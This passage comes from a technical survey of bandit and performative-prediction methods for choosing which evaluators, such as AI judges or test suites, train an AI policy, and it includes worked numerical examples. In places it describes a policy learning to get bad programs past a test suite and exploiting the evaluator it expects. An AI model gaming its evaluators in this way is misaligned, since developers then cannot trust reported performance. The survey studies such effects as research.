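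The full algorithm must also handle sampling noise. In each phase, it spreads trials across the remaining choices and runs each trial until the estimates reach a set accuracy. It then discards the choices it can rule out and doubles the required accuracy for the next phase. It may try a choice that is probably poor, because the data help it estimate how good neighbouring choices are. For a developer, this would mean deliberately training a policy on an evaluator that is probably worse.

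Jagadeesan and colleagues measure success by *performative regret*, which is the total shortfall against the best fixed choice when each choice faces the data it produces. A selector stuck at a poor stable choice keeps adding to this total, even if it has no regret in the sense used by Farina and Perdomo. After T deployments, with losses between 0 and 1, the algorithm's performative regret is at most about

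√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the *zooming dimension*, which reflects how many choices are close to optimal and is at most the number of parameters. The guarantee doesn't require a convex risk. If ε is 0, only the first term remains, because data from one choice then provide information about all the others.

Divided by T, the second term can shrink very slowly. It falls in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), so to cut the average shortfall tenfold, the selector needs a thousand times as many deployments at d = 1 and a hundred thousand times as many at d = 3, which a blend of four evaluators could reach. Each deployment here is a training run long enough for the policy to adapt. Zhao considers the need to explore the whole space a significant drawback of this approach, and such exploration often infeasible in practice.

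Outside drift makes the search even harder because the optimum moves while the selector is looking for it. Lee and Zrnic bound how far several standard algorithms fall short of the moving optimum, but leave open whether better bounds are possible.

### Modelling the response first

If the response has a simple form, a selector can estimate it from a few trials and calculate the optimum. Miller and colleagues do this for responses in which each data point is a random part with a fixed distribution plus a linear function of the choice. They deploy a series of random choices to fit the linear function by least squares, and deploy the choice θ = 0 to collect data without any response. They then simulate the data that any other choice would produce and pick the choice with the lowest simulated risk.

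To get within Δ of the lowest risk, this method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ, where d is now the number of parameters. The usual alternative, estimating the slope of the performative risk by trying slightly different choices, takes about d²/Δ² samples even when the risk is convex.

Miller and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated bank whose loan applicants adjust their finances to get a better credit score. When applicants responded weakly, the two-stage method converged within a few thousand samples, while the slope-based method had not fully converged after a million. Both ended up more accurate than methods that aim for a stable point. When applicants responded far more strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and the retraining methods stopped improving much after about 10,000 samples. The test favoured the two-stage method because the simulated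 applicants responded in exactly the linear way it assumes.

In the original two-evaluator example, the first stage would correspond to training one policy on the judge and another on the tests. If every blend produces a mixture of the two kinds of output, the four error rates are enough to calculate the optimal weight of 5/12 and its error rate of 0.198. But suppose the policy switches abruptly from one kind of output to the other as the weight passes ½, as it can without a KL penalty. At 5/12 it would then write only the outputs that the tests reward, and the error rate would be 0.229, whereas a weight of ½ would have given 0.175. More samples from the two trained policies would not correct the mistake, because it lies in the assumption about how the policy responds to weights between the two extremes.

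Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, analyse this trade-off. The excess risk of a model-based method combines a permanent error from assuming the wrong form of response with one that shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n samples. Methods that assume no particular form avoid the permanent error but learn much more slowly, so a somewhat wrong model can be the better option when data are scarce. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) addresses a related case, where the form is right but its parameters are known only to within certain intervals. This uncertainty leaves an error proportional to the width of the intervals, and no amount of data from the original distribution can remove that error.

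A selector might be able to learn the response from records of past training. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work on when this is possible for predictive models. It can succeed if the records include the predictions and those predictions were suitably randomised. If past predictions were a continuous, fixed function of each case, success is no longer guaranteed, because the effect of the prediction can be impossible to separate from the effect of the case. A selector could have a similar problem. If a team has always used tests for code and a judge for essays, it can't learn from its records how the judge would have changed the code. Assigning some training runs to evaluators at random would make the records more informative.

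### What feedback does a selector get?

Performative confidence bounds require the selector to calculate the loss of every choice on the outputs it observes. When the loss is an evaluator's error rate, the selector can do this by running all the evaluators on the same outputs and comparing their scores with trusted labels. This gives it more information than an ordinary bandit problem, where it would see only the payoff of the option it chose. LASeR saves computation by running only one reward model per batch, so it doesn't get this extra information.

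The extra scores don't help if the goal is better outputs. With a fixed measure of output quality, DPR(θ, θ′) equals PR(θ) for every alternative, as before, so the confidence bounds reduce to

PR(θ) − Lε|θ − θ′| ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ PR(θ) + Lε|θ − θ′|

The limits are now centred on the same value for every alternative, so scoring the current programs with ten more evaluators would not show which one would train the policy to write better programs.

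Either goal also requires trusted labels for the outputs of each trial, and an AI judge can't supply them unchecked. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that saw labelled examples in its prompt and found that an unbalanced set of examples could inflate the accuracy the judge reported but not lower it. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge was still unreliable on individual items. The experiment used only one judge and one judged model. The paper recommends checking a judge against people on every target distribution. For a selector, each new evaluator it trains on creates another distribution to check.

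Correcting a judge for a known preference can also make its judgments worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges that favour longer answers. The correction helped on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality. But on a set of machine-written summaries, where length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores, it made the best summaries harder to find. The judge's verdicts alone could not show whether length was related to quality, so the paper uses a trusted reference to decide when to apply the correction.

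### When labels are biased on hard cases

Trusted labels may be least reliable where a selector most needs them. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is systematically biased on some cases. A share *a* of the cases are hard, and two possible worlds differ only in which answer to the hard cases is better. The learner can obtain *n* labels, each of which compares two answers. The proof assumes that a label on a hard case favours a given answer with probability ½ + *b* in one world and ½ − *b* in the other. On all other cases, a label favours either answer with probability ½.

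Let g be the average value lost by following the best policy for the wrong world. In at least one of the worlds, any learner must then expect to lose at least

(g/4) × exp(−naκ), where κ = 4b × artanh(2b)

With 5% hard cases and b = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.17g after 100 labels and 0.004g after 1,000. It shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate, so it describes how many labels a learner needs and doesn't imply a permanent gap, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

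The paper's stated rule for the labels implies a worse result for the learner than its proof does. Under the rule, labels favour the better answer with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other. But the better answer is also reversed between the worlds, so the labels look the same in both. A learner could not tell the worlds apart with any number of labels, and if each case has two possible answers, it would lose at least g/2 in one of the worlds. This is closer to the situation of a selector whose labelers share an evaluator's blind spots.

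Gaikwad also assumes that the cases come independently from a fixed distribution and that the set of hard cases doesn't change. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a selector, because its choice affects what the policy writes. That choice could also make hard cases more common. Another result in the paper is that if optimisation gives more weight to cases that a learned score rates highly, the share of hard cases grows whenever the score is higher on them than on the rest.

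The proposed remedy is a *calibration oracle*, a detector that flags the hard cases so that the learner can use its labels on them. With the figures above, the learner needs about 230 labels on flagged cases to cut the expected loss to 1% of g, and it has to look through about 4,600 cases to find them. If the detector catches only half of the hard cases, the learner has to look through twice as many. Gaikwad suggests building the detector by training two preference models on different information and flagging the cases where they disagree, though this would miss cases that both models get wrong in the same way. The paper describes simulations to test these ideas but reports no results.

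The detector helps only if, as the proof assumes, labels on the hard cases differ between the two worlds. But under the rule as stated, a majority vote on the flagged cases would give the same result in both worlds. The selector would then need evidence without that bias, such as the results of running a program on new inputs or the judgment of an expert given much more time to examine it.

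## What does an ordinary bandit algorithm miss?

Most bandit algorithms aim for low regret, which compares the selector with the best fixed choice on the data that occurred. It ignores how the data would have changed under a different choice. The performative regret of Jagadeesan and colleagues includes that change, but it assumes that a choice produces the same data no matter how often the selector has already made it. An evaluator might instead help only after many rounds of training, or become less useful as the policy learns to exploit it.

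Suppose a team keeps two copies of a coding assistant and trains one on evaluator A and the other on evaluator B. In each of 200 rounds, the selector picks one copy, which trains a little further and writes a batch of programs. The payoff is the share of those programs that trusted reviewers accept. Suppose also that the copy trained on A has stopped improving and always earns 0.5, while the copy trained on B earns 0.2 on its first use and 0.01 more on each later use, up to 0.9.

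A selector that tries each evaluator once and keeps the one with the higher payoff earns 99.7. Always using B would have earned 155.15, with 39.05 from the 71 uses in which the payoff climbs to 0.9 and 116.1 from the other 129. But after 30 rounds, always using B is 4.65 behind always using A, and it doesn't catch up until round 61.

The selector's regret is only 0.3. We calculate it by keeping the selector's history fixed and working out what each evaluator would have earned in each round. From round 3 onwards, B has been used once and would earn 0.21 per round, so A appears to be the best fixed choice, with a total of 100.

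### Regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that takes the missing response into account. They write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), because it can depend on every choice up to that round. If the selector's choices are x₁, …, x_T, its regret against always choosing y is the expected value of

Σ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)]

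Its *policy regret* is the expected value of

Σ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y)]

In each formula, y is the fixed choice that makes the sum largest. Here "policy" means the selector's plan of choices, not the AI system in training. In the example, the policy regret is 155.15 − 99.7 = 55.45.

The two measures agree when losses don't depend on earlier choices, so ordinary regret is adequate for drift that the selector doesn't cause. When losses do depend on earlier choices, the first formula describes an impossible situation, in which the selector makes different choices but the data still respond to its real ones. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can then get low regret by making every alternative worse. If one action causes all actions to have the maximum loss in the next round, an algorithm that repeats it has almost no regret, though it is only "learning how to make its competitors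 look bad." A selector could likewise get low regret by training the policy into a state where every evaluator does badly.

### How much the past can matter

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if the adversary, which is bandit theory's term for the source of the losses even when it isn't hostile, can base them on the whole past. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take an option y that the selector picks first with some probability p above zero. The loss is 0 in round 1. In every later round, it is 1 if the first choice was y and 0 otherwise. The selector's expected loss over T rounds is therefore about pT, while always choosing any other option would have given a total loss of 0. For example, a selector that tosses a coin to choose its first evaluator has an expected loss of 99.5 over 200 rounds. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because no choice after round 1 affects the losses.

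Another adversary defeats EXP3, a standard algorithm that chooses at random and lowers the probability of options with high past losses. The adversary copies EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. With k options, EXP3 ends up choosing them about equally often and loses about 1/k per round. A selector that always chose the same option would see its loss shrink towards zero, because the copied calculation would keep lowering that option's probability. A policy that exploited whichever evaluator it expected would create a similar problem.

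Low policy regret becomes possible if the adversary has a limited memory, so that the loss depends only on the current choice and the previous m. The method repeats each choice for a batch of τ rounds and gives an ordinary bandit algorithm only the average loss over the batch. Earlier choices can affect the first m rounds of a batch, but after that the losses are exactly what they would have been if the selector had always made the current choice. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

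τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The second term covers the rounds that earlier choices can affect. Longer batches reduce it but increase the first term, because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. EXP3's regret grows as √J, so the best batch length is proportional to T^(1/3), and the leading term of the policy regret is

(m + 1)(7k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

For two evaluators and a memory of ten rounds, this bound is larger than T, and therefore uninformative, until about 13,000 rounds have passed. The proof still gives a useful reason to let the policy adapt before judging an evaluator.

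Arora and colleagues didn't know whether a faster rate was possible. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, a selector needs 1,000 times as many rounds to cut its average shortfall tenfold, compared with 100 times as many when regret grows as √T. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that in a setting where losses can drift, an adversary with limited memory can force the slower rate even when the selector sees the losses of all the options.

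*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) describes an adversary with limited memory, which responds to the learner's last m policies and settles into a fixed response once the learner has repeated one policy m times. In evaluator selection, the policy being evaluated fits this assumption if it adapts within m rounds, and its settled response corresponds to the distribution map D. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows unlimited memory but requires the adversary's total reaction to stay within a limit proportional to √T. An evaluator that greatly changed the policy's behaviour could break this limit.

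The 200-round example doesn't fit the limited-memory assumption, because every past use of B raises its payoff, however long ago it happened. To do well there, a selector needs an assumption about how the payoffs change.

### Rested and restless arms

Bandit researchers distinguish two kinds of change. A *rested* arm changes only when the selector uses it, so its payoff depends on how many times it has been used. A *restless* arm changes over time, whether or not the selector uses it. B is rested. It would be restless if its payoff rose by 0.01 in every round because the kinds of request were changing.

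*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) reviews the main methods for restless arms. A sliding window uses only the results from recent rounds. Discounting gives older results less weight. Other methods look for sudden changes and discard the results from before them. A *variation budget* is an assumed limit on how much payoffs can change in total. For a given budget, the best possible regret grows as T^(2/3).

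The 200-round example shows why forgetting can fail. Suppose the selector keeps only the results from the last 20 rounds and retries any evaluator it hasn't used in that time. It uses B ten times, once every 21 rounds. B's payoff has reached only 0.29 by the tenth use, and the selector earns 97.45 in total, less than if it had never retried B. If B had been restless, its payoff would have been 0.42 when the selector tried it in round 23 and 0.63 in round 44, and the selector would have switched to B.

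A variation budget can be just as misleading. It makes the problem look easy because B's payoff moves by only 0.7 over the whole run, but the theory assumes that the payoff moves while the selector is using another arm. B is a rested arm, so its payoff doesn't change while it is unused, and waiting before the next trial gains nothing.

### Evaluators that wear out

*Rotting* arms lose value. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) introduced the rested version, in which an arm loses value only when it is chosen. One of its examples is an advertisement that becomes less effective each time a person sees it. A test suite could be a rested rotting arm if each round of training on it helped the policy find more ways to get bad programs past the tests.

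The best plan for such arms is always to use the one with the highest next payoff, since the others keep their value until they are used. This plan usually switches between arms, so Levine and colleagues measure regret against the best sequence of choices, a higher standard than the best fixed choice.

The SWA algorithm first uses every arm M times, then always picks the arm with the highest average payoff over its own last M uses. Because the window counts uses rather than rounds, an arm's past payoffs stay in its average while the arm goes unused. With K arms over T rounds, and M proportional to (T/K)^(2/3) apart from a logarithmic factor, the regret grows roughly as K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

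In one simulation, one arm paid 0.5 on average throughout, and another paid 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that. Over 30,000 rounds, always using the second arm would earn 16,500 on average, but switching to the first after 7,500 rounds would earn 18,750. A version of SWA that doesn't need to know the length of the run beat both the sliding-window and the discounted algorithms in all 100 repetitions. In two other simulations, it beat each of them in at least 97 of 100 repetitions. Levine and colleagues also tested a selector that was given the possible types of decay, and it did better still.

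*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) improved the rate for rested arms to nearly √T, the same as for arms that don't change. RAW-UCB, the algorithm by Seznec and colleagues, also achieves this and works for restless rotting arms. For each arm, it calculates

the smallest value, over h, of (average of the last h payoffs) + σ√(2α ln t / h)

and picks the arm for which this is highest. Here h runs from 1 to the number of times the selector has used the arm, σ is the noise level, and α sets how cautious the estimate is. If payoffs can only fall, an average of past payoffs tends to be too high as a forecast of the next one. Every h therefore gives a valid upper limit once we add the margin for noise, and RAW-UCB can take the lowest.

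Apart from logarithmic factors, RAW-UCB's regret grows as √(KT) for rested arms and as (VKT²)^(1/3) for restless arms with a variation budget V. If restless payoffs stay constant over S stretches and fall only between them, regret grows as √(SKT). These are the best possible rates, and RAW-UCB achieves them without the user having to specify which case applies.

The guarantee disappears if some arms are rested and others restless. Suppose a panel of reviewers earns 0.5 per round but is available only for the first 100 of 200 rounds. A test suite earns 1 per round for its first 100 uses and nothing after that, because the policy has learned to beat it. A selector that always takes the higher current payoff uses up the tests first and earns 100, but using the reviewers first would have earned 150. Seznec and colleagues prove that this greedy selector can lose at least T/4 over T rounds, even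 if it is given every current payoff. Any selector that has to learn the payoffs can lose at least T/8, because there is no way to tell in advance whether the rested arm will lose its value.

### Evaluators that pay off late

Rested arms whose payoffs grow with use are called *rising*. A demanding test suite might be a rising arm if the policy fails nearly everything at first and learns useful skills only after long training. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) shows that this case is much harder than the rotting case.

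If payoffs never fall with use, the best plan is to stay with one arm for the whole run, but it is hard to know which one. Without further assumptions, any selector can lose at least about T/12, even if it sees the payoffs without noise. Requiring the payoffs to be *concave*, so that each gain is no larger than the one before, lowers this figure only to T/64.

The reason is that two arms can look identical for a long time. Suppose another evaluator improves in the same way as B but stops at 0.4. The selector can't distinguish the two until the 22nd use, and if it has the worse one, it will have lost 4.3 by then compared with using A. That risk is worth taking in the original example. But if the run were ten times as long and each gain a tenth as large, the test would take 202 uses and the loss would be about 40. The loss therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

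Better guarantees are possible if the gains shrink quickly enough. The algorithm by Fiandri and colleagues, R-ed-UCB, makes an optimistic forecast for each arm. If there is no noise, the forecast in round t for an arm with n uses is

last payoff + (t − n) × last gain

Because the gains never increase, this forecast is at least as high as the payoff the arm would reach by its t-th use. In the 200-round example, R-ed-UCB tries each evaluator twice, returns to A, and switches to B for good at about round 31, when the forecast for B passes 0.5. It earns about 144.

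Noise makes small gains hard to detect. If the reviewers check 100 programs per round, sampling error alone is about 0.04, four times B's gain per use, so R-ed-UCB must estimate the payoff and the gain from averages over many uses. If the n-th gain is at most 1/nᶜ with c above 3/2, its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). For c between 1 and 3/2, the rate is T^(1/c), and at c = 1 or below there is no useful guarantee. Fiandri and colleagues also prove that with noise, any selector's worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3). If two problems can look identical for T^β uses, this lower bound gains a term of order T^β.

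A sliding window can work on rested arms, but without a guarantee, and the experimental results are mixed. In a test with 15 rising arms, a sliding-window version of Thompson sampling had the lowest regret and R-ed-UCB came second. R-ed-UCB clearly did best when the better of two arms became apparent only after many uses. It also did best on a more realistic task, choosing among seven learning algorithms that classified 50,000 film reviews as positive or negative.

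When low regret is impossible, a selector can aim for a guaranteed fraction of the best total. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) reviews such results for payoffs that rise with diminishing gains. With k arms, a deterministic algorithm can guarantee at most a fraction proportional to 1/k, while a randomised algorithm can guarantee nearly 1/√k. Going from 4 evaluators to 16 would therefore cut the guaranteed fraction to about a quarter of its previous value for a deterministic algorithm and about half for a randomised one.

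The rising model already has uses in AI training. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes TI-UCB, which divides a fine-tuning budget among candidate language models on the assumption that performance rises and then levels off. Learning curves can be less regular. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) trained candidate policies for simulated robots and found that further training could improve them, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Their method fits a straight line to each candidate's recent results, forecasts its performance with a margin for uncertainty, and switches to another candidate when the upper limit of that candidate's forecast is higher. It consistently did better than committing to one candidate or dividing the budget equally.

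Bozkurt and colleagues judge the selector only by the best policy it produces, not by the total payoff along the way. This suits a developer who will release only the final model. Early losses from B would then matter only because they use up the training budget.

### When the options are themselves learners

A selector can also make an option look bad by rarely choosing it. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) studies a *master* algorithm that chooses among several learning algorithms. In each round, only the learner that the master picks receives feedback on its decision. If a learner explores at first and does well only later, the master may start choosing others before that learner has enough data to improve. The master may then have low regret measured against the learners' actual results but do much worse than the best learner would have done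 alone.

The impossibility proof uses four actions with fixed losses. One learner considers only actions 1 and 2, and the other only 3 and 4. One pair has losses of 0.1 and 0.2 in an unknown order, and the other pair has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. Each learner tries one of its actions in round 1 and uses the loss to pick which of the two to play from then on. If it doesn't see that loss, it chooses at random for the rest of the run.

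The master can try only one learner's action in round 1, and in at least one version of the problem it has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong learner. If it does, the result shows that the other pair is better, but the other learner has already missed its only chance to find out which action to use. That learner then chooses at random, losing an average of 0.05 per round for the rest of the run, whereas it would have made at most one mistake if it had run alone.

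Those learners are unusually fragile. Agarwal and colleagues show that a master can do well if its learners are stable, meaning that their regret grows at most in inverse proportion to the probability of being picked. A learner picked with probability 1/20, for example, could have at most 20 times the regret it would have if it were always picked. Their algorithm, CORRAL, divides each observed loss by the probability of picking that learner, which makes the loss estimates correct on average. As a learner's losses accumulate, CORRAL shrinks its probability only in inverse proportion to them, whereas EXP3 can shrink it exponentially. When a learner's probability reaches a new low, CORRAL makes larger adjustments to it from then on so that the learner can recover quickly.

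With M learners, CORRAL's regret is at most of order √(MT) + M·R(T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where R(T) is the regret of the best learner running alone. The developer has to know R(T) roughly in advance to get this guarantee.

*Regret balancing* is a simpler approach, due to Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*. It estimates how much each learner has lost so far and picks the one with the smallest estimate. That learner has either performed well or had few chances, so both good and neglected learners get turns. If learner i has earned Rᵢ in nᵢ uses, its estimated regret is

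nᵢb − Rᵢ

where b is an optimistic estimate of the best possible payoff, equal to the highest value of (Rᵢ + U)/nᵢ among the learners. The developer supplies U, an upper limit on the best learner's regret.

In the 200-round example, B earns 24.85 less in total while it is improving than a constant payoff of 0.9 would. With U set to 24.85, regret balancing uses A 63 times and B 137 times, and earns about 130. With U set to 5, it uses B only 23 times and earns about 96, less than the selector that tried B once. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that a selector generally needs this kind of information in advance to do nearly as well as possible, unless it can also try the underlying actions directly. Even if the best learner's regret grows only logarithmically, a selector's regret can't in general grow more slowly than √T.

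*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (2023) introduced versions that estimate the learners' regret during the run, including D³RB, which ORSO uses. These algorithms can benefit when the same learner performs very differently from one run to the next. When they chose among identical copies of one unreliable learner, they had much less regret than the learner had alone. But ORSO's guarantee doesn't cover the 200-round example, because B trails A in total payoff for its first 60 uses and then overtakes it.

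### One policy shared by all the evaluators

The rested model fits the 200-round example because each evaluator trains its own copy of the policy. If the evaluators share a single policy, as in LASeR, using A also changes how useful B is. Training with A could teach the policy skills that B's harder tests require, or habits that training with B then has to undo.

The totals below compare three plans for the 200 rounds under different assumptions about this effect. A still earns 0.5 on every use, and each use of B still raises B's payoff by 0.01. B's payoff stays between 0.2 and 0.9.

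| Effect of each use of A on B's payoff | Always B | Alternate, starting with A | A for 30 rounds, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155.15 | 115.15 | 143.15 |
| Raises it by 0.01 | 155.15 | 127.75 | 159.80 |
| Lowers it by 0.01 | 155.15 | 70.00 | 143.15 |

If A undoes B's progress, alternating works badly because B never earns more than 0.2. A selector that explored by switching often would rate B as useless, even after 100 trials. If A prepares the policy for B, the best of these plans starts with A and does better than any fixed choice. Policy regret against the best fixed choice would then be too low a standard, because the order of the evaluators also matters.

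The case where A helps B is also hard to recognise. B's payoff rises by 0.01 in every round, whichever evaluator the selector uses, so the records look exactly like outside drift. The two would look different if the team paused training or added a third evaluator that didn't help B.

A shared policy also changes how long old results remain useful. A rested arm's last payoff is still correct after a long break, so the selector should keep it. But if the policy has since trained on A, an old result for B describes a policy that no longer exists. Testing B again would give a current figure, but it wouldn't show how B would do after prolonged use.

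Models with memory can represent such effects. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026) studies bandits in which the payoff depends on a window of past actions, so using one action can change the value of another. One of its proofs uses a problem in which the average payoff is zero until the learner has repeated one particular action enough times to fill the window, so a learner that tried each action only briefly would not discover the payoff.

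Testing every possible history would take too many trials. With four evaluators and a policy that depends on the last ten choices, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, histories. To learn from fewer trials, the selector needs an assumption about how the effects of successive evaluators combine.

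## What changes when past choices leave lasting effects?

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, avoid tracking every possible history of choices by assuming that the past matters only through the current data. If d is the current distribution of data and θ is the next choice, the next distribution is

d′ = Tr(d; θ)

where Tr is a fixed *transition map*. The basic theory is the special case in which d has no effect.

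For a selector, d would be the distribution of the policy's outputs. A full description of the state would include the weights, because two policies with different weights can produce the same answers, and the same evaluator may then change those policies in different ways.

In one example from Brown and colleagues, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its final response in each round. Suppose the coding assistant moves a tenth of the way. Let p be the share of its programs that resemble those of a policy trained on the AI judge, A, and let w be the weight on A. The next share is then

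0.9p + 0.1w

As in the original example, the error rates are 0.20 + 0.10p for the judge and 0.25 − 0.20p for the test suite, B.

### When a choice and its data settle together

A choice no longer determines the data by itself, so Brown and colleagues define equilibrium as a *stable pair* of a choice and a distribution. Repeating the choice must leave the distribution unchanged, and no other choice can have a lower loss on that distribution. In the example, a weight of 1/6 on A is part of a stable pair only once p has also reached 1/6.

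Their convergence theorem uses one number, ε, to limit two effects. A change of one unit in the current data can change the next data by at most ε, and so can a change of one unit in the choice. With smoothness β and curvature γ as before, retraining in every round converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

Without memory, εβ/γ < 1 was enough for retraining to settle. To show that the stricter condition is needed, Brown and colleagues consider a forecast θ with squared-error loss, where the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ and d is the last outcome. Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so the next one is 1 + 2εd. At ε = 0.6, the outcomes keep growing, from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37. If the outcome were just 1 + 0.6θ, retraining would settle at 2.5. Because of memory, raising the forecast by one unit and keeping it there adds 0.6 to the next outcome but 1.5 in the long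 run.

Since β is at least γ, the condition requires ε to be below ½. The theorem therefore can't cover an assistant that keeps 90% of its old behaviour from one round to the next, even if the selector gives its loss some curvature. Brown and colleagues acknowledge having no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is.

When ε is below 1 and the choice is held fixed, the data eventually settle to a distribution that depends only on that choice. The optimal choice is the one with the lowest loss after the data have settled. For strongly convex losses, a stable choice lies within 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) of an optimal one. This is the earlier distance bound divided by 1 − ε, so memory also weakens the guarantee that a stable choice is close to optimal.

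### How long to keep an evaluator before judging it

Brown and colleagues also study a rule that retrains only once the data have almost settled under the current choice. Their bounds on the number of rounds needed to get within a distance x of the stable pair are on the order of log²(1/x) for this rule and log(1/x) for retraining every round.

They compared a similar pair of rules on simulated loan applicants in three groups. Each group reacted to news of the bank's model after a different delay. When applicants responded weakly or moderately, updating the model every third round required fewer retrainings than updating it every round. Updating every round always converged in fewer rounds. Accuracy was usually high long before the models stopped changing.

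A selector also has to wait before it can measure an evaluator's performative risk. When the assistant switches from A to B, B's error rate starts near 0.05 and climbs towards 0.25. It reaches 0.18 after 10 rounds and 0.23 after 20, and takes 29 rounds to come within one percentage point of its final value. By round 20, it is rising by only about 0.002 per round, while the sampling error with 1,000 labelled programs is about 0.013. An error rate that looks flat is therefore weak evidence that the policy has finished adapting.

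Waiting doesn't help if the selector then makes the wrong comparison. Suppose it always switches to the evaluator with fewer errors on the latest outputs. Its long-run average error rate depends on how often it reviews the choice:

| Rounds between reviews | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 |
| 20 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.262 |

When the selector reviews its choice every round, it uses A one round in five, and the slow policy responds much as it would to a blend of A and B. When reviews are 100 rounds apart, the policy adapts almost fully between them and the old cycle returns. To benefit from the longer wait, the selector should compare A's error rate at the end of A's stretch with B's at the end of B's. Those rates are 0.30 and 0.25, so B is the better choice, and staying with it would keep the average error rate at 0.25.

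### A guarantee for any history

Farina and Perdomo extend their result on no-regret algorithms to data that depend on past choices in any way at all. Let Dₜ be the distribution of data in round t, which may depend on every choice up to then. They call the choices θ₁, …, θ_T a *performatively stable sequence* if, for every fixed alternative θ,

(1/T) Σ [average of ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from Dₜ]

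is at most a term that shrinks to zero as T grows. Any deterministic no-regret algorithm produces such a sequence, with an expected gap of at most Regret/T. The earlier proof carries over because it needs the algorithm to fix θₜ before the data point appears, but doesn't need to know why Dₜ has the form it does.

Like ordinary regret, this guarantee ignores how the data would have differed if the selector had used θ from the start. For example, on the outputs that actually occurred with the selector that reviews its choice every round, B alone would have had an error rate of 0.210, slightly below the selector's 0.215. But if the selector had used B throughout, the policy would have adapted to B and the error rate would have been 0.25.

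Memory also makes the result harder to use. Drawing at random from the saved choices recreates the data that go with each one when there is no memory, but with memory the order and timing of the choices matter too. If the selector used A a fifth of the time but in very long stretches, the average error rate would be 0.26 instead of 0.215.

### When the policy changes its own environment

An assistant that works with a user over many steps influences the situations it faces next. Reinforcement learning describes this with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies the case where the rewards and transition probabilities both depend on the policy as a whole. For example, users tired of padded answers may rate the same answer lower,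 which changes a reward. They may also start running code without reading it, which changes the transition probabilities after the same answer.

The definitions of stability and optimality carry over if we replace the data a policy produces with the environment it produces. Mandal and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions to show how a stable policy can differ from an optimal one. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, action a gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and action b gives 0.5 + 0.2θ, where 0.2 is an illustrative value. Action b never gives a smaller reward than a, so the stable policy always chooses b and receives 0.5 per step. But a policy with θ = ¼ averages 0.525 per step, because choosing a some of the time raises the reward from b.

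Repeated retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty on concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, the theorem requires a penalty coefficient of about 197,000, which would overwhelm rewards between 0 and 1. In simulations where other agents could override the learner's moves on a grid, a coefficient of 1 was enough when those agents responded smoothly, but retraining failed to converge when they responded very sharply. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to environments that adjust over several deployments. It covers delayed retraining and a mixed version that converges faster.

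All these methods look for a stable policy, whereas Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for an optimal one. Their algorithm makes small random changes to the current policy in opposite directions and evaluates each variant in the environment that variant produces. It averages over many such pairs to estimate the direction in which performance improves, then adjusts the policy in that direction.

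In the two-action example, testing θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.15 would give payoffs of 0.509 and 0.521, so the algorithm would raise θ. Retraining at θ = 0.1 would instead compare payoffs of 0.48 from a and 0.52 from b, and move θ to 0.

Chen and Huang prove that their method gets as close as desired to the optimum of an objective that also rewards randomness in the policy. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that every state comes up often enough, and that the reward for randomness is strong compared with the environment's response. The number of evaluations grows roughly as the fourth power of the accuracy, so ten times the accuracy takes about 10,000 times as many. This would be infeasible if each evaluation meant training a language model until it and its users had adapted.

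### Why transitions are harder than rewards

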